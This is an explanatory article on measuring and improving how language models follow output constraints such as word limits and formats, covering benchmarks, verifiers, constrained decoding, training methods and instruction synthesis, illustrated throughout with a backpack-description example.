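# Training language models to follow fine-grained output constraints: instruction synthesis, PPO, DPO and KTO

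## Output constraints and how following them is measured

Many instructions to a large language model specify more than the topic of the answer. A shop may need a product description that fits a box on its website, or a developer may need an answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Models often do the task but miss such constraints, so developers have built several ways to make them comply. Some methods restrict which words a model can produce. Others train the model further on example answers, comparisons between answers or the results of automatic checks. Three algorithms are common in this training: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). To tell whether a method helps, researchers first have to count how often a model complies.

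An instruction consists of a task and a set of constraints, which are stated conditions the answer must meet in addition to doing the task. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, write the set as C = {c₁, c₂, …, cₘ} and describe the usual test of adherence as checking the answer against the whole set. Each check has a yes-or-no result, so if the limit is 50 words, an answer of 51 words fails just as an answer of 500 does.

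Suppose a shop asks a model to describe a backpack in at most 50 words, using all five listed facts, adding no other facts and writing no commas. The facts are 28 litres, 900 grams, recycled nylon, a padded laptop sleeve and a two-year warranty. Describing the backpack is the task, and the other four requirements are constraints on the output.

The word limit and the comma ban are hard constraints, which means that a program can check them, however easy or difficult they are to meet. The other two are soft constraints, because checking them takes judgement. A keyword search for the five facts would miss "twenty-eight litres" and would accept "lacks a padded laptop sleeve". The ban on further facts is even harder to check, because careful readers could disagree about whether calling the bag "light" adds a sixth fact or loosely restates 900 grams. Even hard constraints can be ambiguous. Zhou,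 Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, concede that very few instructions can be verified by a program in every case.

### Two ways to count

Here are three answers that a model might give to the backpack instruction.

| Answer | At most 50 words | No commas | All five facts | No other facts | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "This recycled nylon backpack holds 28 litres and weighs 900 grams. It has a padded laptop sleeve and a two-year warranty." | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
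| B: "This waterproof recycled nylon backpack holds 28 litres and weighs 900 grams. It has a padded laptop sleeve and a two-year warranty." | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| C: "At 900 grams, this recycled nylon backpack holds 28 litres. It has a padded laptop sleeve." | yes | no | no | yes | 2 of 4 |

The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. The all-constraints rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint in their instruction. For m answers, where answer i faces nᵢ constraints and sᵢⱼ is 1 if it meets constraint j and 0 if it does not:

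$$\text{per-constraint rate}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}n_i}\qquad\qquad \text{all-constraints rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is zero if any constraint fails. For the three answers, the per-constraint rate is (4 + 3 + 2) / 12 = 75%, and the all-constraints rate is 1 / 3, or about 33%.

The shop would care about the second number, since it cannot publish a description that promises a waterproof bag. The first number is more forgiving, even of a useless answer. The single word "Backpack" respects the word limit, contains no comma and adds no facts, so it meets three of the four constraints, as many as answer B. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of open Arabic-centric models, guards against some answers of this sort by treating coherence and the right language as implicit instructions. An answer that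 violates either one scores zero, however many explicit constraints it meets.

### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring checks the whole output exactly as the model produced it. If the model puts the line "Sure, here it is:" above answer A, the checking program reports a violation because that line contains a comma, even though the description itself has none.

Zhou and colleagues added a loose score to catch such cases. Their program makes eight versions of each output, including the unedited original, by applying every combination of three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, and the last line. The constraint counts as met if any version passes the check, so the backpack description with its chatty opening line now passes.

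Loose scoring also passes some answers that should fail. If the model puts each sentence of answer C on its own line, deleting the first line removes the comma, and the answer passes the comma ban. Zhou and colleagues warn of the same problem with word counts, where cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit. Because loose scoring checks each constraint separately, an answer can pass one constraint with its first line and another without it, even if no single version passes both.

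The gap was modest in their own 2023 tests. Loose scoring raised the all-constraints rate of GPT-4 from 76.9% to 79.3%, and that of Google's smaller PaLM 2 S from 43.1% to 47.0%. But a few points are enough to hide the difference between two training methods, so a comparison is only useful if both sides use the same scoring. Strict scoring is safer when the output goes straight into other software, where a friendly opening line is unwanted.

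### What verifiers get wrong

A verifier checks whether an answer meets one constraint. It can be a short program for hard constraints. For soft ones, researchers mostly use a judge model, a second language model that receives the instruction and the answer and returns a verdict.

A program applies its rule the same way every time, so its mistakes come from the rule. A program that splits text at spaces counts "two-year" as one word, while one that also splits at hyphens counts it as two. An answer near the 50-word limit can therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Formatting can also cause mistakes. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model reproduces a required closing phrase correctly but sets it in bold, so a plain text search doesn't find it.

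Better figures on these errors exist for mathematics than for output constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports results for both kinds of verifier on answers to 500 maths problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The judge model wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds the same tendency more widely: rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting good answers, and judge models tend to err by accepting bad ones. However, programs that test computer code often accept too much because their tests cover too little, and the survey concludes that the direction of the error depends on what the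 verifier checks and who built it. The comma check also errs by accepting too much, since it passes any text without a comma, even nonsense.

The most useful evidence on how well models judge output constraints comes from *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). *IF-CRITIC* tested several models on answers whose constraints people or programs had already labelled as met or violated, and computed an F1 score for each label. F1 for violations combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports, and a perfect score is 1. On a sample from CFBench, a Chinese benchmark described below, the judges that examined one constraint at a time scored as follows.

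| Judge model | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.934 | 0.794 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.919 | 0.689 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.891 | 0.459 |

The high scores in the first column mean little. Annotators had marked 252 of the 1,070 constraints in this sample as violated, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.87 in that column. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct barely improves on this. The second column shows whether a judge can find a violation, and even the strongest model makes many errors there. In the backpack example, the judge has to notice the word "waterproof" in an otherwise faithful text.

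Judge models also count badly. When Wen and colleagues prepared training data for their own judge, they had a script measure the relevant passages and passed the numbers to the model that wrote the verdicts. Removing this step did more damage than removing any of the other three filtering steps in their procedure. It therefore makes sense to use code for whatever code can check and a judge model for the rest.

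### IFEval, FollowBench and CFBench

IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers only hard constraints. It has 25 types of checkable instruction, including word limits, required and forbidden keywords, numbers of bullet points, JSON output, all capital letters and a ban on commas. The researchers added one to three of these at random to simple base prompts. They used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts, such as those asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words, and then to vary the wording of the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, producing a set of 541. One prompt combines a word count, a ban on commas and a requirement for at least three highlighted sections, and three small programs check the answer.

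GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval, and by December 2025 Dong and colleagues had measured 95.9% for GPT-5. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Dong and colleagues had corrected prompts they found flawed or ambiguous. Even so, top IFEval scores now have little room to rise. This does not prove that strong models have mastered hard constraints in general. On IFBench, a newer benchmark with 58 other constraint types, the best score listed in May 2026 by Ai2, the research institute behind it, was 82.9%.

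*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes soft constraints. It starts from a plain request and adds one constraint per level, up to five, which shows at what point a model begins to fail. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The 820 instructions cover constraints on content, situation, style, format and the pattern set by examples, as well as mixtures of these. In 2023, GPT-4 managed 3.3 consecutive levels on average, and adherence generally fell as constraints accumulated.

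In FollowBench, programs score the closed questions and a judge model scores the open ones. The judge sees every earlier level of the instruction along with the final one, which helps it pick out each added constraint. On 100 test cases, its verdicts agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% when it didn't see the earlier levels. Jiang and colleagues also tried a standard prompt that asks for an overall quality score from 0 to 10, counting anything above 5 as full compliance. Agreement was only 67%, since a judge that isn't asked about the constraints tends to grade general quality instead of compliance. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time, so 88% is about the highest agreement this test can show.

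For the third benchmark, *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 800,000 user queries from the logs of language model websites and over 300,000 items from standard language-processing tasks. They filtered these down to about 30,000 instructions, extracted some 5,000 distinct constraints and had experts sort them into 10 categories with more than 25 subcategories. The benchmark consists of 1,000 Chinese samples, half easy and half hard, with an average of 4.2 constraints each. Each sample has a checklist, and GPT-4o judges the answer against every item.

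One of the ten categories is contradictory constraints, which no answer can satisfy together. CFBench includes them because they are common in real queries, but they may make a perfect all-constraints rate impossible. Perhaps for similar reasons, CFBench has a third measure, which weighs constraints by importance. An answer passes if it meets every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones.

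The names of the rates are a trap for anyone who reads these papers side by side.

| Benchmark | Its name for the per-constraint rate | Its name for the all-constraints rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| FollowBench | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
| CFBench | constraint satisfaction rate | instruction satisfaction rate |

IFEval uses "instruction" to mean a single constraint, while CFBench uses it to mean the whole request. The terms "hard" and "soft" in FollowBench are unrelated to hard and soft constraints. CFBench computes its per-constraint rate by taking the share of constraints each answer meets and averaging those shares, rather than pooling the constraints from all answers. If one answer meets its only constraint and another meets one of four, the pooled rate is 2 / 5 = 40% and the CFBench average is (100% + 25%)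 / 2 = 62.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest model in CFBench's published results, which reach early 2025. It met 90.8% of constraints by that average and satisfied every constraint in 69.9% of samples (52.4% on the hard half). Wen and colleagues later measured smaller open models of the kind that most training studies use, and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied every constraint in 46% of samples and the 32-billion-parameter version in 55%. Training researchers also still use FollowBench. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it for constraints that code cannot check, but with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of the version of GPT-4 that Jiang and colleagues used. Different judges make different mistakes, so scores from papers that use different judges cannot safely be compared.

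### The vocabulary of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Training changes these probabilities. In this setting, researchers call the model they are training the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Each action is a token in the model's answer.

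Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most direct kind of training, teaches by imitation. Developers train the policy on an instruction paired with a good answer, such as the backpack instruction with answer A, to make that answer more probable. Basic SFT data contains no bad answers, so nothing in it marks "waterproof" as a mistake.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same instruction, with the better one marked. The mark applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't identify which difference made that answer better. This is easy to work out when the answers differ in only one word, but two answers that a model writes independently differ in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to any constraint.

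A policy that earns credit only for short answers without commas can learn to reply with a single irrelevant word, such as "Backpack". Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, called the reference policy, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. Wen and colleagues trained their judge model this way. After SFT, they made two copies of the model, trained one on preference pairs, and kept the other fixed as the reference.

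A reward model is trained, usually on many preference pairs, to score answers. Unlike a constraint-by-constraint judge, it gives one score for the whole answer. Most reward models learn what people like in general, and this transfers poorly to constraints. Wen and colleagues assembled pairs of answers in which only one met every constraint, and tested whether Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong general reward model, scored that answer higher. On four sets of such pairs, it did so between 57% and 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

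## Controlling output without retraining the model

Training takes data, money and access to a model's weights. Developers without these can still block unwanted tokens as the model writes, improve the prompt, reject bad answers and ask again, or alter the model's internal activity. Blocking tokens gives the strongest guarantee.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break a rule. The developer writes the rule as a text pattern, a grammar or a JSON Schema, a standard way to describe the fields a JSON document must have and what each may contain. A program called an engine then enforces the rule in four steps.

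1. The engine turns the rule into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the 50-word limit, the state is the number of words so far. For nested formats such as JSON, the engine also records which brackets are still open.
2. Before each new token, the engine finds all the tokens that could still lead to a valid output from the current state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking.
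4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model picks a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

If p is the model's own probability for the next token xᵢ after the text so far, x₍<ᵢ₎, and V is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability q is

$$q(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\in V]}{\sum_{t\in V}p(t\mid x_{<i})}$$

where the indicator in bold is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest. Suppose the backpack description so far is "This recycled nylon backpack", and the model gives "holds" 0.5, a comma 0.3 and "weighs" 0.2. The comma ban removes the comma, and dividing by the remaining 0.7 gives "holds" 71% and "weighs" 29%.

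The engine allows the end-of-text token only once the output is complete, so a finished output always fits the rule if the engine implements the rule correctly. But a token limit can cut off a JSON document halfway, and an unfinished output may not fit the rule. A reasoning model can reach the limit before it starts its answer. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies the rule to the answer but not to the reasoning, so a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning returns an empty answer.

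A rule can also block more than the developer intended. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a production system in which a JSON Schema stopped models from using their tools, because the mask removed the tokens that start a tool call. The answers still fitted the schema, so a format check would not have caught the fault. A valid format also does not make the content true. A description that calls the bag waterproof can fit any ordinary schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies wrong answers in valid schemas as the worrying case for small models.

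### How masking distorts the output

Masking checks whether a valid ending is possible, but not how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. After A, its continuation fits the grammar only 1% of the time, while after B it always does. Masking permits both tokens because each can lead to a valid ending, so the output still starts with A 90% of the time.

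The result is very different if the model writes freely and a filter discards the invalid outputs. Valid outputs that start with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Only about 8% of the remaining outputs (0.009 / 0.109) start with A.

The comma ban can cause the same problem. A model that opens a sentence with "Weighing 900 grams" would normally put a comma next. Masking allows the opening but blocks the comma, which forces the model to generate a continuation it would otherwise rarely produce.

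Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this. It multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would reach a valid output from there if it wrote freely:

$$q^{*}(x_i\mid x_{<i})\propto p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\;c(x_{\le i})$$

In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which gives A the correct 8%. For a real grammar, computing c means adding up the probabilities of a vast number of continuations, so every practical method estimates it. One method, ASAp, samples outputs and removes the probability of each invalid one it finds. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this works when a few errors make up most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many different errors. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before its estimates start to converge.

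Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, avoid this search by training a small separate model to predict c from the engine's current state and the candidate token. It learns from 1,000 freely generated outputs per grammar, and the language model itself stays unchanged. Across their test grammars, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times smaller than with plain masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and was, on average, even further from the correct distribution. These methods restore the model's own preferences among valid outputs, which helps only if those preferences were good.

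### Speed and schema coverage

Finding the permitted tokens is slow if the engine has to check the whole vocabulary at every step. *XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine that checks in advance the tokens whose validity doesn't depend on the context, which leaves few to check during generation. The paper reports speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines and almost no added delay.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared constrained decoding engines on about 10,000 real JSON schemas. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote function calls, unconstrained generation took 15.4 milliseconds per token, llama.cpp and Outlines each took about 30, and Guidance took 6.4. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it skips the model's calculation for some of the text that the schema already determines, such as a required field name.

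Geng and colleagues also measured how often each engine produced a document that fitted the schema.

| Method | Function calls | Schemas with 30–100 fields | Schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% | 12% | 9% |

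The failures have different causes. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second time limit. XGrammar accepted most schemas but enforced some of their rules too loosely. In an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, it let through at least one invalid document in 38 categories, compared with one category for Guidance.

OpenAI and Google offer constrained decoding as a service, where the developer sends a schema along with the prompt. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because the service refused many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields, but every document it produced for those was valid. OpenAI's row is not directly comparable with the others because the open engines all ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

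These figures describe software from early 2025, and *XGrammar-2* (2026) has since introduced a successor to one of the engines. The ranking also comes from an interested party, because Geng and colleagues publish the benchmark through the Guidance project.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a fixed format. It tested them on school maths problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of four names (Last Letter), and tracking who holds what after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). Free text generally scored best and JSON mode, which asks for JSON without enforcing a particular schema, scored worst. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

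Part of the performance loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the two conditions had used different prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, a schema or JSON. Kurt works for .txt, the company behind Outlines, so he has a commercial interest in the question. When he reran the tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, constrained output scored slightly higher on all three tasks, including 77% against 73% on Last Letter.

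In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced Kurt's result for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% with OpenAI's schema service. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with scores of 93% in free text and 66% with the schema service.

Both the prompt's request for a format and the mask that enforces it could reduce accuracy. Kurt's Last Letter comparison isolated the mask's effect by using the same JSON prompt with and without it, but covered only one model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured both effects in six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the prompt, which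 limits how much accuracy grammar-aligned decoding could recover. Masking raised the share of validly formatted outputs from 56% to 92%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that masking alone cannot hurt. Take a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, and suppose the correct answer y* fits the rule. If Zₜ is the share of probability on permitted tokens at step t, then

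$$q(y^{*})=\frac{p(y^{*})}{\prod_t Z_t}\ge p(y^{*})$$

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so masking never lowers the correct answer's probability. This is consistent with the distortion in the earlier example, where masking leaves the valid outputs that start with B at 10% and raises those that start with A from 0.9% to 90%. No valid output becomes less likely, but all the probability removed from invalid outputs goes to valid ones that the model would rarely have written.

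In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, masking matched or beat free generation under the same prompt. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that used knowledge of the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters on Last Letter. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it from the required format, so masking can raise the score just by repairing the format. Lee and colleagues try to recover such answers before scoring them.

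How much a format reduces accuracy also depends on the model and the schema. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked for detailed JSON on hard maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers ran out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough tokens to finish. When the prompt asked for the same details in prose, Haiku lost only 8 points.

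By contrast, Lee and colleagues found almost no loss for Haiku 4.5 and two other recent closed models when the prompt asked for a format and no masking was used. Their schemas had just two fields, for reasoning and answer, while Fan's also required an analysis of the problem and a check of each step. Strong models can still lose some accuracy. In Fan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, though that is only seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

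The best-supported remedy is to let the model answer in free text first and format the answer afterwards. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a second call that only reformatted the answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) likewise has the model write a free draft before a constrained final version. For a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, this raised the share of correct and valid answers from 15% to 39%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by doing both steps in one call, switching the mask on when the model produces a chosen trigger token.

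The backpack description needs little reasoning, but its prose could still suffer. Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered writing quality scores by 5 to 16 points across five models. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse.

### Requiring particular words

Before schema engines became common, researchers in machine translation used lexically constrained beam search to force chosen words into a sentence. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. The constrained version groups them by how many required words they already contain, so that an output with a rare required word isn't dropped in favour of a more fluent one without it. This method can force "28 litres" and "padded laptop sleeve" into the backpack description, but the model could still write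 that the bag lacks one.

### Prompting and retrying

A prompt can state any constraint but can't guarantee that the model will follow it. With only a prompt and two examples, the small Llama model in the table above produced valid documents for 90% of the function-call schemas but only 13% of the largest schemas. Examples help most when they match the task closely. Kurt noticed that the example in the Last Letter prompt had two names, although every question had four. Under a strict text search for the answer, the original outputs scored 35%, while his rerun with a four-name example scored 65%.

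A developer can also check each answer and ask again if it fails. If each attempt independently meets the constraints with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For four attempts, that chance is 94% when s = 50%, but only 19% when s = 5%. The real figure is often lower, since a model that misinterprets an instruction once is likely to do so again.

Retrying avoids the distortion that masking causes, because it filters complete outputs. In the earlier example with A and B, the correct share of the loop's outputs, 8%, would start with A, and each output would take about nine attempts on average. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) makes such loops more efficient by recording invalid openings and excluding them from later attempts. On two tasks with strict grammars, it was 3.3 to 7 times as efficient as an earlier adaptive method.

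A second call can also repair a failed answer instead of generating a new one. When Tam and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku to fix outputs that a program couldn't read, scores improved for JSON and YAML, a similar format. Asking a model to criticise its own reasoning is less dependable. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) found that forcing such criticism into a schema lowered accuracy from 50% to 38%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A case study on JSON Schema's website calls retry loops expensive, slow and unreliable, but it promotes .txt's constrained decoding and gives no measurements to support this claim.

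For soft constraints, the judge's accuracy limits how well the loop works. Suppose 20% of the backpack descriptions add no facts, and the judge accepts all of these but also 30% of the rest. Then 45% of the accepted descriptions add no facts (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.24)). Allowing more attempts makes the shop more likely to get an accepted description, but the chance that this description adds no facts stays at 45%.

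### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes, called activations. Researchers run the model on requests with and without an instruction such as "answer briefly" and take the average difference in activations at one layer. This difference is a steering vector v, and during generation they add it to the activations h with a chosen weight α:

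$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that raising the weight on a length vector made answers steadily longer. Vectors for an exact number of sentences moved answers closer to the target, but lengths still varied. Excluding words was harder, and some vectors meant to suppress a word promoted it instead. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. Steering therefore suits preferences such as "fairly short" better than a strict limit of 50 words. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer.

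### What each method can do for the backpack description

| Method | At most 50 words | No commas | All five facts | No other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | guaranteed | guaranteed | exact phrases only | only with fixed wording |
| Lexically constrained beam search | no | no | exact phrases only | no |
| Prompting | more likely | more likely | more likely | more likely |
| Checking and retrying | reliable check | reliable check | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |
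| Activation steering | shorter on average | perhaps fewer | no | no |

Even the two constraints that an engine can guarantee need care. JSON Schema has a keyword for limiting characters but none for limiting words, so the developer has to write the word limit as a text pattern. If the description is inside a JSON document, the comma ban must apply only to the description, because JSON uses commas between fields. An engine can also stop the text after 50 words and leave a last sentence that doesn't make sense.

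Constrained decoding can rule out extra facts only if the developer fixes nearly all the wording, for example with a template that lets the model choose only the order of five approved sentences. Otherwise, the shop can mask commas, ask for about 40 words to leave a margin, count the words in code and have a judge check the facts. If the model often adds "waterproof", many attempts will still fail, and the judge will miss some of the false descriptions.

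## Instruction synthesis: training on generated examples that meet constraints

Training can make a model more likely to comply on its first attempt, but it takes thousands of instructions, each paired with an answer that meets the constraints. People write such examples slowly and often make mistakes when an instruction has many constraints. Developers therefore have language models generate both the instructions and the answers, a method known as instruction synthesis.

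### From a plain task to a training example

Pipelines for instruction synthesis differ in detail, but most include steps like these.

1. Take a seed task. This is a plain request, often from a log of real chatbot conversations, such as "Describe this backpack" with the five facts attached.
2. Choose constraint types. The pipeline picks them from a list, either at random or by asking a model which ones suit the task. Here it picks length, punctuation and content.
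3. Insert the constraints. A model makes each type concrete and writes it into the request: at most 50 words, no commas, all five facts, no other facts.
4. Check for conflicts. A model looks for constraints that no answer can satisfy together. An extra demand to open with "Light, tough and roomy" would clash with the comma ban, so the pipeline drops it or discards the instruction.
5. Generate answers. One or more models write several answers, such as A, B and C from the earlier table.
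6. Verify them. Programs count the words and look for commas, and a judge model compares the text with the five facts.
7. Filter. Only answer A meets all four constraints, so the pipeline keeps A and discards B and C.
8. Run SFT on the instruction paired with answer A.

The model learns from every answer that passes the filter. If the pipeline checked only the word limit and the comma ban, it would also keep answer B, which would train the model to write "waterproof".

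### MulDimIF

In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 9,106 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They varied the instructions in three ways to find out which kinds of constraints are hard for models.

One dimension of MulDimIF is the pattern, or how an instruction presents its constraints. The instruction can list them as numbered rules after the task, work them into the text, or put three solved examples with the same types of constraint before the task. Another dimension is the category of constraint. Content constraints cover keywords, punctuation and required opening or closing marks, and format constraints cover structures such as JSON and tables. Language constraints include capitalisation, and length constraints limit words, sentences or paragraphs. All of these are hard constraints, so the comma ban and the word limit would fit MulDimIF,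 but the ban on further facts would not.

The difficulty level is the number of constraint categories in one instruction. A Level I instruction has one or two constraints from a single category. Each further level adds another category, again with one or two constraints, so a Level IV instruction has four to eight constraints.

GPT-4o inserted the constraints, then checked that the text stated all of them and that none conflicted. Ye and colleagues describe the construction as fully automated, but six students spent four weeks reviewing and correcting every instruction and the programs that check the answers.

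On the 1,200 test instructions, the average accuracy of 18 models fell from 80.82% at Level I to 36.76% at Level IV. Some drop is inevitable because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every constraint. If the four categories were independent and each as hard as the single category at Level I, accuracy at Level IV would be 0.808⁴, or about 43%, which accounts for most of the drop. The other six points could come from constraints interfering with one another or from some categories being harder than others.

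The way constraints were presented also affected the results. Llama-3.1-70B met every constraint in 68% of instructions that came with solved examples, 54% of those that listed the constraints and 48% of those that stated them in running text. Most models did best with examples, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did worst with them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the averages don't describe today's strongest systems.

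Ye and colleagues trained on the other 7,906 instructions, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of SFT. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same instruction. The reward was the number of constraints met. The table gives the share of answers that met all constraints before and after training, with strict scoring on IFEval.

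| Model | MulDimIF test | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% → 88.1% | 70.8% → 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.7% → 82.1% | 61.6% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 56.2% → 86.9% | 82.4% → 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 64.4% → 85.8% | 86.9% → 86.9% |

The MulDimIF test comes from the same pipeline as the training data and uses the same constraint types, so it is easier to improve on than IFEval. Llama-3.1-8B gained 52 points on MulDimIF but only 8 on IFEval, where it still had 29 points of room. Much of the training seems to have taught these particular constraints rather than constraint following in general. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning gained 7.7 points on MMLU, a knowledge test, and lost 10.1 on MBPP, a programming test.

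Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to changes in the attention modules, the parts of the model that let each token draw on information from earlier ones. When they compared the parameters before and after training, the attention modules had changed most, and the changes were fairly even across layers. They also estimated how much each word of the instruction influenced the output in several examples, and found that words stating a constraint, such as "5 words", had more influence after training.

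A model could plausibly follow a word limit better when it gives more weight to the words that state the limit. But the parameters that change most don't necessarily produce the gain. A direct test would be to restore the original attention parameters in the trained model and check whether the improvement disappears, but Ye and colleagues report no such experiment.

One of their examples also shows a limit of the training. The instruction is to explain how to pronounce "Gaza" in Arabic, with every word capitalised. Unlike the original model, the trained model capitalises every word, but its phonetic transcription now begins with a z sound instead of a g. A program that checks capital letters cannot detect this.

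### Other ways to build the examples

Early pipelines made simple tasks harder. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In Evol-Instruct, a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction to make it more difficult. In Conifer, GPT-4 adds constraints at several levels of difficulty. Conifer also orders its training examples from easy to hard. Guo and colleagues object that models asked to rewrite instructions tend to come up with similar constraints each time, which limits how many useful ones a pipeline can add.

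Crab starts with an existing answer and has a model infer constraints that the answer meets, such as "use at most 50 words" and "mention the warranty". This avoids conflicting constraints, since the answer meets all of them. However, the answer's writer never saw the constraints, so the example doesn't show a writer adjusting an answer to meet them.

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces AutoIF, a method that generates the verifiers too. It starts with a few handwritten constraints and has a model produce variations. For each constraint, the model writes several checking programs and several test cases. For the comma ban, a test case might be the text "Light, tough" with the expected result "violated". AutoIF keeps a program only if it runs and gives the expected result on more than half of the test cases. It keeps a test case only if more than half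 of the programs give its expected result.

The same model writes the programs and the test cases, so it could misread a constraint the same way in both. AutoIF therefore has the model translate each program back into natural language, and a second model compares the result with the original constraint. But AutoIF discards a program only if the two contradict each other. A program that limits characters instead of words might pass this check, because a response can meet both limits.

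AutoIF then attaches the constraints to real user requests. This can create absurd combinations, such as a news article of two words, so a model scores how well each request and constraint fit together. Only 26% to 34% of the samples scored high enough, depending on the model used. The developers of Qwen2, a family of open models, used AutoIF to train its instruction-following version. AutoIF's main limitation is that it covers only hard constraints.

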